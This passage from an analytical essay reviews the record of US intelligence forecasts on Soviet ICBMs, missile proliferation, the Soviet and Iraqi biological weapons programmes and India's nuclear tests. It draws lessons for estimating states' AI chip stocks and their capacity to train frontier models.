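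The objection is strongest for Taiwan, because American pressure contributed to its decision. The 1974 estimate may have been a reasonable forecast of what Taiwan would have done if the United States had stayed out. But the agencies wrote that Taiwan would probably build a bomb, and their readers were the people best placed to prevent it. The agencies could have given two probabilities, one with American pressure and one without. Chip-based forecasts face the same problem, since officials who read that China will have a certain number of chips in two years can change the export rules.

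### What carries over to chip counts

The error about Soviet uranium could easily happen again with chips. Analysts had a supply estimate that seemed scientific but left out sources they didn't know about, and they used it to dismiss evidence of what the Soviets were doing. More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate for China is smuggled or rented, and those are the least certain parts of the estimate. If a Chinese company releases a model that it couldn't have trained according to the chip count, the count is the first thing to doubt. Large orders for cooling equipment or high-bandwidth memory could reveal a hidden cluster, just as the calcium revealed Soviet uranium production.

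Bollfrass found that intelligence was typically less accurate for nuclear programs that imported their equipment, even though shipments leave records abroad. This finding applies directly to smuggling. American and British agencies watched Pakistan's chief buyer, A. Q. Khan, from early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass also found that larger and more complex programs were harder to judge, so a country with many data centers may be harder to assess than one with a single supercomputer.

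The American timeline also has an equivalent in AI. An analyst might assume that a follower will need at least as many months to go from one model to the next as the leading laboratory did. The Soviets showed that this assumption is unsafe, because a follower already knows what works. AI developers can learn even more from the leader because they can read its papers and use its products.

The false-alarm rate for nuclear weapons applies less well to AI. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons decided against it because the weapons were expensive, had no commercial use and would have angered their allies. A general-purpose AI model has paying customers, so companies with enough chips often build one without waiting for a government to decide. Past overestimates of nuclear proliferation alone therefore don't justify lowering the estimated chance of a new frontier model. The nuclear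 record is more relevant to a particular military system, which a government has to want and pay for. The pattern may not be stable even within nuclear history, as Kaplow finds that the causes of proliferation have changed over time.

Forecasts are also harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, and Truman knew about the Soviet test within weeks. The analysts of 1958 could see that governments they had suspected weren't building bombs, and correct their forecasts by 1960. A secret AI model produces no debris, so an analyst who wrongly predicts that an army won't have one may never find out. Forecasters can partly make up for this by stating in advance the system, the user, the date, the probability, and the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

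## Missile forecasts: what could be built and what was built

Forecasts about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, are easier to check than forecasts about nuclear warheads. An ICBM needs a large launch site, and its makers must test it in flight, where other countries can track it. US intelligence tried to predict how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in the early 1960s and, a generation later, which other countries would build them.

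### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. By December US intelligence was warning that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Analysts soon lowered the figure, but it stayed well above the number the United States planned to build, and the difference became known as the missile gap.

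| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* explains how the heads of the intelligence agencies reached the February 1960 figures. They had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were making, so they estimated how many Soviet leaders might want by calculating how many it would take to wreck American bomber bases and missile sites, given assumptions about accuracy and reliability. They concluded that a crash program could put 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but they saw no sign of one and settled on 140 to 200. Their forecast allowed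 for intent and was less than half of what they thought Soviet industry could manage, but it was still at least five times too high.

Six months later, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify a single operational launching site or any troops training to use one. They drew up three illustrative Soviet programs, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA found the 400-launcher program most believable, the Air Force chose 700, and the Army and Navy chose 200.

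The Army objected that its colleagues were ignoring evidence, since somebody should have found signs of ICBMs if the Soviets were deploying them in quantity. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the opposing argument that the United States couldn't watch most of Soviet territory, so the Soviets could have deployed missiles undetected. This argument was reasonable, but it meant that estimates of the number of missiles depended almost entirely on assumptions about Soviet goals. British analysts had much the same raw evidence but estimated the ICBM program more accurately because they started from different assumptions.

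The agencies knew their position was weak. In an unpublished briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers for production and deployment. They gave estimates because the United States had no answer to the ICBM and its defense planners needed a figure.

### What the photographs corrected

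The answer came from aerial and satellite photography, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which the CIA later judged somewhat high. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and many suspected sites were empty. Of the five confirmed or possible launching complexes, two were in places nobody had suspected.

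The Soviet Union had enough factories, but its first ICBM, though powerful and reliable, was too cumbersome to deploy widely. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had watched the first missile perform well in tests, but they could learn little from those tests about how awkward it would be to put into service.

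Meanwhile, Soviet industry was building shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. The photographs supported an estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for these. In February 1960 the agencies had forecast 250 for mid-1961, so their forecast was close for these missiles but far off for the longer-range ones. They correctly judged that Soviet industry could build hundreds of missiles, but misjudged which missiles Soviet leaders would order.

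The photographs also gave forecasters a better method. They based the high end of the mid-1963 forecast on 25 existing launchers, eight complexes already under construction and four more due to start by the end of the year, with eight launchers in each:

25 + (12 × 8) = 121, or roughly 125

For the low end, the agencies assumed ten existing launchers and 64 more at eight new complexes, for a total of 74. This was partly guesswork, because they had not found all of those complexes, but it started from construction already under way. The expected buildup did come. In October 1963, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) forecast 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964.

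Sites under construction showed only what the Soviets would have ready in about two years, the time it took to build a missile site. The agencies declined to give a number beyond mid-1963, partly because they thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided. Later in the decade they did forecast further ahead, but they tended to guess too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes this to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or pass the United States. Satellites had made the count of existing launchers accurate, but the errors in long-range forecasts had shifted from too high to too low.

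The photographs also did not end the argument about how many launchers existed in 1961. The Air Force lowered its estimate, but only to about 50, and nobody could rule out launchers that the photographs had missed because nearly half the likely areas were poorly covered.

### Three judgments about new missile states

By the 1990s the question was whether a poorer country, such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq, would build an ICBM. The answer mattered because the United States was deciding whether to build a national missile defense, which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union restricted.

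The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995) considered the motives, technology and economies of 18 countries. It concluded that none except the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states by 2010. It included a faster case, in which North Korea might have such a missile as early as 2010, but judged it unlikely. It ruled out an Iranian ICBM within 15 years.

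Members of Congress attacked this forecast as complacent, and some alleged that politics had influenced it. Richard Davis of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had narrower criticisms. In *Foreign Missile Threats* (Davis, 1996), he pointed out that the analysts had stated their main judgment as a certainty while admitting to large gaps in what they knew, and that they hadn't explored unlikely futures that would change that judgment.

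A panel under the former CIA director Robert Gates found no political interference and thought the technical case was even stronger than the analysts had made it. But the Independent Panel's *NIE 95-19* (1996) criticized the analysts' reasoning about motive. They had neglected motive for ICBMs because they considered the technology out of reach, but had dismissed a technically feasible cruise missile attack from a ship because they couldn't see a motive for it. The panel recommended a "red team" of inventive engineers to look for routes to a missile that the agencies hadn't thought of.

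Congress was not satisfied and created a second body, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, known as the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld. Republican leaders nominated six of its nine members and Democratic leaders three, according to *What we did* (Garwin, 1998), an account by one of the Democratic nominees. All nine signed its conclusions in July 1998. They judged that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten, and that the United States government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

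The commissioners gave three reasons for expecting faster progress than the agencies did. New missile states didn't need the accuracy, safety or numbers that the superpowers had demanded. They could get extensive help from abroad, which the 1995 analysts had called a "wild card". And they had become better at hiding their work.

### The August 1998 launch

On August 31, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a rocket called the Taepo Dong-1. US intelligence had expected a two-stage missile, but the rocket had a third stage. Although that stage failed, the launch showed that North Korea had some of the main technologies an ICBM requires.

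The launch made the commission look prescient. It was good evidence for one of the commission's claims, that outsiders could miss something important until a missile flew, but much weaker evidence for the five-year figure. The protection a weapon needs to survive reentry into the atmosphere would have taken up about two-thirds of what the rocket could carry that far, leaving too little for an early nuclear warhead. In 1994, American agencies had expected North Korea to flight-test its new missiles years before it did, so their forecasts had not been too relaxed about the schedule.

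The launch changed how the agencies wrote their forecasts. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. Robert Walpole, the officer responsible, explained the new approach to the Senate in *The Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (2000). He said that earlier estimates had concentrated on what was likely and the commission only on what a country could do, and that an honest analysis needed both. The published summary records some analysts' objection that so much attention to what countries "could" develop made implausible missiles seem more credible.

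The threat also looked closer because the agencies had changed what they were measuring. Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, identified three changes and argued that they explained almost all of the difference from earlier estimates:

| | 1995 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What a country will probably do | What it could do, alongside what is likely |
| Target | The 48 contiguous states | Any part of the 50 states |
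| Event that counts | Deployment | First flight test |

The change of target cut the required range by about 5,000 kilometers, since Alaska's Aleutian Islands stretch far toward Asia, and the change of event moved the date about five years earlier. Walpole sensibly justified the second change by arguing that a country wanting only to frighten Washington might test a missile once and start making threats. But a test doesn't always lead to a weapon soon afterward. India had flown its Agni missile by 1994 and still had no version in production in early 2000.

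### How the forecasts turned out

The 1999 analysts had expected North Korea to fly the larger Taepo Dong-2 that year. North Korea first flew it in July 2006, and it failed in less than a minute. A related rocket put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. North Korea tested its first true ICBM on July 4, 2017, and another of the same type later that month. In November it tested a bigger one with enough range to reach the whole United States.

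The forecasters' 1995 judgment was therefore right about every country they treated as hostile. They were wrong to state it as a certainty, but even the faster case they thought improbable was seven years too early.

Whether the 1999 forecast for North Korea was right depends on the standard used. If a space rocket counts as a potential ICBM, as it did in the forecast, the 2012 launch came in time. If only a test of an actual missile counts, North Korea was two years late. Under the older standard, which required a deployed missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states, it was even later.

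The Rumsfeld Commission's forecast is harder to score. Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, noted that five years after the commission's report, none of the new missile states had flown anything with even half the range of an ICBM. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, concluded that the commissioners had been wrong about these countries' intentions, how fast they could work, or both. A defender could argue that the forecast's five years start only when a country decides to build an ICBM, so the 2017 tests were on schedule if Kim Jong Un, who took power in December 2011, made that decision in 2012. But the commissioners also wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. That weakens the defense, because if North Korea was already trying in 1998, it took 19 years.

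In 1999, most of the analysts thought Iran was likely to test an ICBM by 2015, some thought it very likely, and a few gave it less than an even chance. Iran tested none by then. If those phrases meant 70%, 90% and 40%, their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.81 and 0.16, where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. One case can't show that the few with the best score were better forecasters. The analysts were right that Iran would probably test a space launcher by 2010, as it used one to put a satellite into orbit in February 2009. So Iran gained much of the technology needed for an ICBM but did not use it for one. For years its commanders said publicly that they were keeping their missiles to a range of about 2,000 kilometers.

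In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could develop a militarily useful ICBM by 2035 if it decided to, a later date than in earlier judgments of what Iran "could" build. Israel bombed Iranian missile factories and launchers the following month, and Israel and the United States both attacked Iran's missile forces in 2026. These attacks came too late to explain why Iran had no ICBM by 2015, but they make the 2035 date doubtful. Lost factories and engineers would lengthen the work, while the attacks may have given Iran's leaders a stronger reason to start it. An analyst would have to revise the estimates of capacity and intent separately, perhaps in opposite directions.

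The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and removed the government whose plans the analysts had been trying to predict, so their forecasts for Iraq could not be tested.

### Planning for the worst and predicting it

The best argument for a "could" standard is that when a defense takes longer to prepare than the warning lasts, planners have to act on what a rival could do. Suppose a rival needs five years to build a missile after deciding to, and keeps its decision secret for the first three, which leaves two years of warning. The American missile defense under discussion in 2000 would have taken about five years to build, so a government that waited for proof would have been about three years late.

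The record of the 1960s also supports giving an upper limit alongside the best guess. Analysts who had wrongly predicted a missile gap went on to underestimate the Soviet buildup, and a reader who saw only their best guess would have been unprepared for it.

Problems arise when readers treat the upper limit as a forecast. Cirincione observed that "could" means "remotely possible" to some people and "will" to others. Thielmann blamed the commission's report, together with the North Korean launch, for the end of the ABM Treaty and for huge spending on defenses against missiles that did not exist. He may overstate the report's influence, since officials had other reasons for wanting to leave the treaty, but people did cite it as proof of a growing danger. Analysts also risk little by saying "could", because outsiders seldom know when a serious attempt began and so can't show that it took too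 long.

The standard also makes it easy to leave out politics. In September 1999, within weeks of the new estimate, North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles and the United States eased its sanctions. The estimate's published summary did not discuss the negotiations, even though their outline was already known. A forecast that included them might have come closer to 2006, the year the Taepo Dong-2 was first flight-tested.

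In August 1960, the Army took a better approach, which let its generals prepare for a working Soviet ICBM force without anyone having to believe that one existed. The Army believed that the Soviets could at most fire a few ICBMs in an emergency, probably from their test site, but added that it would be prudent to assume, for planning purposes, that they already had a working force.

### "Could train a frontier model by 2028"

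Suppose an analyst writes that state X could train a frontier model by 2028, and that X has a cluster of 200,000 H100e. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If 30% of that goes into useful calculation, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, gives:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about as much compute as xAI may have used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The analyst's statement is true if "frontier" means the frontier of 2025. But if the compute used in a frontier training run keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, a leading model in mid-2028 will take about 74 times as much, and X will fall far short. The analyst has to choose one definition of "frontier" and keep it. Otherwise, next year's report may present a change in definition as a new threat.

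The statement also needs a starting date. The final run uses a fifth or less of a program's compute, so the same cluster would need at least 500 days for the whole program. To finish by the end of 2028, X would have to start by August 2027. A falsifiable version would be: "If X assigns 200,000 H100e to the project by August 2027, it could finish a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028."

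The analyst should then separately estimate the probability that X will assign the chips, and give evidence for that estimate. If the estimate is 15%, a ministry that needs three years to prepare may still plan as if X will go ahead, but it should label this a planning assumption. If the cluster is still serving online shoppers after August 2027, the analyst has to withdraw the 2028 date or explain where X got more chips.

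## Biological programs, where equipment reveals little

Biological weapons programs need nothing as conspicuous as a missile's launch site or flight tests. They use much of the same equipment as vaccine plants, breweries and university laboratories, so a count of that equipment shows a country's capacity to make biological weapons but almost nothing about whether it is making them.

UN inspectors in Iraq learned how common the equipment is. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of banned weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October that year lists the 79 biological sites that UNSCOM was monitoring:

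| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Research institutes and universities | 35 |
| Breweries, distilleries and dairies | 13 |
| Diagnostic laboratories | 8 |
| Vaccine and drug plants | 5 |
| Buyers and distributors of supplies | 5 |
| Developers of equipment | 4 |
| Developers of products | 4 |
| Sites known to have had a significant role in the weapons program | 5 |

An analyst who took suitable equipment as a sign of weapons work would have been right about five sites and wrong about nearly all of the other 74. The equipment has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is about as likely to be present when no program exists as when one does. Finding it should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate of whether there is a program.

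A small program can also matter. UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reported in its summary *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) that Iraq's biological program was much smaller than its chemical and missile programs, and the most secret of the three. Missiles were easier to track. In *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC points out that a country like Iraq would have to import specialized machinery to make its own missiles, and that such imports are hard to hide.

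### The Soviet program behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but kept developing them. From the mid-1970s it built up Biopreparat, a huge research organization that it presented as civilian, as Hoffman recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

Western governments got their first strong clue about the Soviet biological weapons program from an accident. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified files to trace the American response. The news reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, and at first the CIA found too little evidence to blame a weapons site. Once they knew where to look, analysts went back over satellite images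 and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city, and a visit by the Soviet defense minister.

Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten infected meat. US agencies did not believe them. An interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the compound still had an active weapons program, according to an *Intelligence Assessment* from about March 1980 that the State Department later published. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks, but it saw no adequate evidence that the site was producing weapons at the time.

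Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, doubted even the link to weapons. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge nobody substantiated. As late as 1989, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

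Meselson changed his mind after taking a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The agencies had therefore been right about the cause more than a decade before anyone could prove it. Meselson and the agencies still disagreed about what the compound had been doing. He estimated that only a tiny amount of anthrax had escaped, which could have come from defensive research the convention allows, while American specialists thought the release was far larger.

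The accident exposed one site, but the rest of the program stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the organization was. The British told the Americans, and in May 1990 the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow delivered a protest.

Internal papers that Hoffman obtained show that Soviet officials were deceiving one another as well as foreigners. In January 1990 the defense minister blocked a modest proposal to share information with the United States because it would contradict years of denials. The day after the protest in May, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent President Gorbachev an account of the program so selective that it would have misled even a spy who stole it. In August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart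 still said "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

After the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin admitted to President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and he repeated this in public in May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the accident. He said that Soviet leaders had ordered the military to scrap the production facilities there, but that the laboratories had moved to another region and continued their work. A senior defense ministry official was still denying the accident in 1998.

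US agencies were right that a program existed but underestimated its size. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a full-scale biological weapons effort, and Wampler and Blanton judge that even these accusations "understated the problem". For example, the Soviet Union had replaced the Sverdlovsk plant with a more productive one at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Americans learned its full extent only after Kazakhstan became independent and let a US team visit in 1995.

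The civilian cover explains much of this error. According to former participants, the Soviet government had moved weapons research into civilian institutes and founded new ones for the purpose. An institute that claims to work on vaccines can justify owning everything a weapons laboratory needs. The Sverdlovsk accident may also have misdirected Western attention, because the long argument about it concerned a military compound while the program was growing in places that looked civilian.

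### Iraq's unexplained imports

Iraq's biological program was also larger than Western intelligence had thought. Before the Gulf War, US agencies judged that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. Iraq later declared about 30,000, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of intelligence on Iraq, a chapter of the Robb-Silberman report. Coalition aircraft flattened the chemical weapons plant at Muthanna, which had gun towers and three perimeter fences. But they did not bomb Iraq's main biological plant, Al Hakam, because it looked harmless, according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council.

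After the war, Iraq told UNSCOM that it had only ever had a small research program, with ten staff who had written ten papers. UNSCOM did not believe this, partly because of the secrecy it described in an earlier *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, April 1995). Iraq said Al Hakam was an animal feed plant, intended to be among the largest in the world. Yet it could not show that it had ever announced the project, no foreign supplier had visited the site, and the buyers had given a false destination when ordering its equipment.

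The strongest evidence concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture on which laboratories grow bacteria. A state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them:

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

The manufacturer guaranteed the product for four or five years. It had also arrived in drums much too large for a hospital to finish before the contents spoiled. The inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage and asked what had happened to the other 17. They checked each of Iraq's answers:

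| Iraq's explanation | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The large order was a one-time mistake | Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990, while the health ministry kept placing its usual small orders |
| The missing 17 tonnes went to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991 | Nobody had resupplied those hospitals, although plenty of the same material was in storage |
| Documents showed the deliveries | Iraq admitted that it had "recreated" the documents |

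UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make agents for biological weapons. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted running an offensive program and producing such agents, but denied putting them into weapons. On August 7 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

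Five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, the inspectors had already worked out that the program existed and Iraq had admitted it, so he did not expose it alone. Iraq made the admission partly because it hoped that doing so would help end economic sanctions. But if Kamel had stayed, the inspectors might have waited much longer to learn about the bombs and warheads.

The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives Iraq's total imports of medium before 1991 as 42 tonnes, which would make the missing amount 20 tonnes instead of 17. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted its later production figures to explain the missing medium. In January 1999 the United Nations (1999) still could not present a reliable balance of what Iraq had acquired, used and destroyed. Inspectors could tell from import records that Iraq had a hidden program, but not how large it was.

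### From "could" to "has"

After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, US agencies could not tell what its ordinary laboratories and factories were doing. Their earlier estimates said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" them, and that most parts of the program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

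After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological weapons program. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had given up its large-scale ambitions after UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. Iraq still had trained scientists and some plants it could have converted to small-scale production, so the older judgment about what Iraq could do remained correct.

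The WMD Commission traced the change mainly to one informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who said Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and, apart from one meeting in 2000, kept Americans away. The US Defense Department's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to check his reliability, which it considered the analysts' job. The analysts found him credible because his reports were detailed and technically plausible, but a well-informed liar could have given equally detailed and plausible reports.

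The estimate attributed its claim about mobile plants to several sources. The three besides Curveball had each supplied a single report. US officials had already declared one of the three a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report. Another took back his story in 2003.

Analysts who count reports instead of sources can become far too confident. Suppose one report is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. A hundred such reports, if independent, would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. But if all hundred come from one man whom nobody has checked, together they may be little stronger as evidence than the first alone.

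Evidence against Curveball's story made little difference. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. A CIA memorandum argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the plants were "well hidden".

This reasoning is backward, because a failed search can't by itself make the plants more likely to exist. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding the plants if they exist. Failure is 80% likely if they exist and certain if they don't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Five independent failures would lower an initial belief of 70% that the plants exist to about 43%. An analyst who thinks Iraq is very good at hiding things can argue that the drop should be smaller.

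Some CIA officers objected. At a heated meeting in December 2002, one argued that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. An analyst defended him, and her view prevailed. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council without hearing about the doubts. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

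The commission, which the president had appointed, found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimate. It blamed a shortage of intelligence and poor analysis. It also wrote that a lying source is worse than no source, a line the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. That seems right in this case, because without Curveball the agencies might well have kept the word "could".

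### Why the earlier inference worked

Before 1991, US analysts studied Iraq's laboratories and factories and estimated its output at about a thirtieth of what it later declared. In 2002 they studied the same kind of equipment and concluded that Iraq had weapons it did not have. The equipment was consistent with both conclusions, so the analysts' assumptions determined which one they reached. Their earlier underestimate had made them more suspicious, but they knew no more than before about what went on inside the buildings.

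The inspectors of 1995 were suspicious too, but they had evidence that an innocent country would have been unlikely to produce. The imports were almost 200 times the benchmark set by hospital use. The inspectors could visit sites and question staff, and they asked the governments of supplier countries for information that did not depend on Iraq's account. Iraq also had a real chance to clear itself, since genuine delivery records or replacement orders would have supported its story. The analysts of 2002 had no such benchmark and almost no access to their main source, and they treated evidence against their theory as a sign of Iraqi deception.

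The inspectors' claim was also more modest than the 2002 estimate. They wrote of a high risk that Iraq had made biological agents in the past and asked for an explanation, whereas the estimate described weapons that supposedly existed then.

Unexplained imports can be good evidence that a country once made something, but they are much weaker evidence that it still has it ten years later. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, so it could not prove the weapons were gone. In 2002 US analysts wrongly took its failure to account for old stocks as one more sign that it still had them.

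UNMOVIC was more careful, sorting the gaps into 29 groups of unresolved issues and suggesting what Iraq could do to settle each. In its review of the lessons, it warned that making a country prove a negative leads to "unending inspections".

### Large training runs and small models

Like laboratory equipment, AI chips reveal little about their purpose, and civilian ownership doesn't rule out military use, as Biopreparat showed. But large AI programs are easier to monitor, because a site that can train a frontier model needs cooling equipment large enough to show up in satellite images, as at Horinger. A biological program need not leave any such trace.

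UNSCOM's comparison of imports with civilian need has a rough equivalent for chips. Nick Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk implied that China's known AI services and training runs need about 558,000 H100e, and China has about 1.8 million within its borders. Idle chips, experiments and errors in the estimate could easily explain why China has a little over three times the estimated need. Such a comparison would not reveal a secret program with 10,000 H100e.

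The comparison would work better for a single owner. If a company with few customers installed 20,000 H100e, an analyst could ask who was using them and check the answer against contracts and electricity records. Even a convincing answer would not stay valid for long. Chips last for years, unlike the growth medium that laboratories use up, and their owner can put them to a new use at any time.

Small specialized models are much closer to the biological case. Consider a model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training takes:

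6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ operations

A hundred H100s running at 30% of their rated speed would finish in a little over two days. They would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, and many thousands of ordinary data centers each draw more than that. The same chips would need about 530 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that training Grok 4 may have taken.

An analyst asked whether a state has a small military model should therefore assume that the state has the hardware, since almost any state with a university computing center could train one. The analyst has no reason to lower the probability if the state lacks a large cluster, and hardly any reason to raise it if the state has one. The estimate has to depend on what people inside the program say or on evidence of the system in use. If the only evidence is one insider's account, the analyst should first establish whether that person had access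 to the project and whether anyone else can confirm the work. Until then, the evidence shows only that the state could have such a model.

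## Allowing for sudden political change

A political discontinuity can upset any forecast, whether the project needs a large cluster or a hundred chips. The nuclear record contains at least five kinds, which differ in what happened to capacity and to its use:

| Kind of break | Case | Capacity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new government uses an old capability | India, 1998 | Unchanged | Restraint gave way to open testing |
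| Leaders give up weapons | South Africa, 1989–91 | Material and skills mostly kept | From bombs to medical isotopes |
| A state collapses | Ukraine, 1991 | Unchanged, under unclear control | From Soviet deterrent to bargaining chip |
| A threatened leader orders a crash program | Iraq, 1990–91 | Unchanged | Reactor fuel assigned to a bomb |
| Work stops while equipment stays | Iran, 2003 | Grew in later years | Bomb design halted, enrichment resumed |

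None of these changes began with new equipment, so an analyst who watched only facilities would have had no warning of them.

### India's new government

After its nuclear explosion in 1974, India did not test another nuclear device for 24 years. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998) notes that specialists knew throughout this period that India could test again at any time. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006) contains forty documents showing that US agencies had followed India's reactors, uranium and plutonium since 1958. The agencies still gave no warning of the 1974 test or the 1998 tests.

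The agencies made one good forecast in between. In late 1995, American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's test site. The US ambassador showed a picture to the principal secretary of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would backfire. In January 1996, the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly predicted that there would be no test, according to documents that Burr published. Rao was under pressure from nuclear scientists and the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), but he also wanted to avoid sanctions and keep opening the economy. The bureau thought it would be typical of him to let the scientists prepare a test but not carry it out.

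That forecast depended on Rao, whose government fell a few months later. The BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister and authorized test preparations, but lost power in less than two weeks. That August he asked the US ambassador what would happen if India started underground tests, and the embassy concluded that he would favor testing. He returned to office in March 1998 with a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". India tested on May 11 and 13, less than two months after he took office.

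On April 13 a CIA paper on the new government had suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. There were some grounds for this, since all the major Indian parties wanted to keep the option of building weapons, Vajpayee had a reputation as a moderate, and his coalition lacked a majority. The Arms Control Association's *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons* reported that BJP leaders had toned down their language since the election. Indian officials told American visitors that they would first fully review security policy. They also hid the preparations at Pokhran much better than in 1995, probably because the Americans had shown them what a satellite could see.

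A low opinion of India's capacity also contributed to the surprise. Specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought India's scientists knew their designs were inadequate and would fear a failed test. After the tests, the CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah concluded that officials had expected the BJP to behave like a Western party, which may drop its promises once in office.

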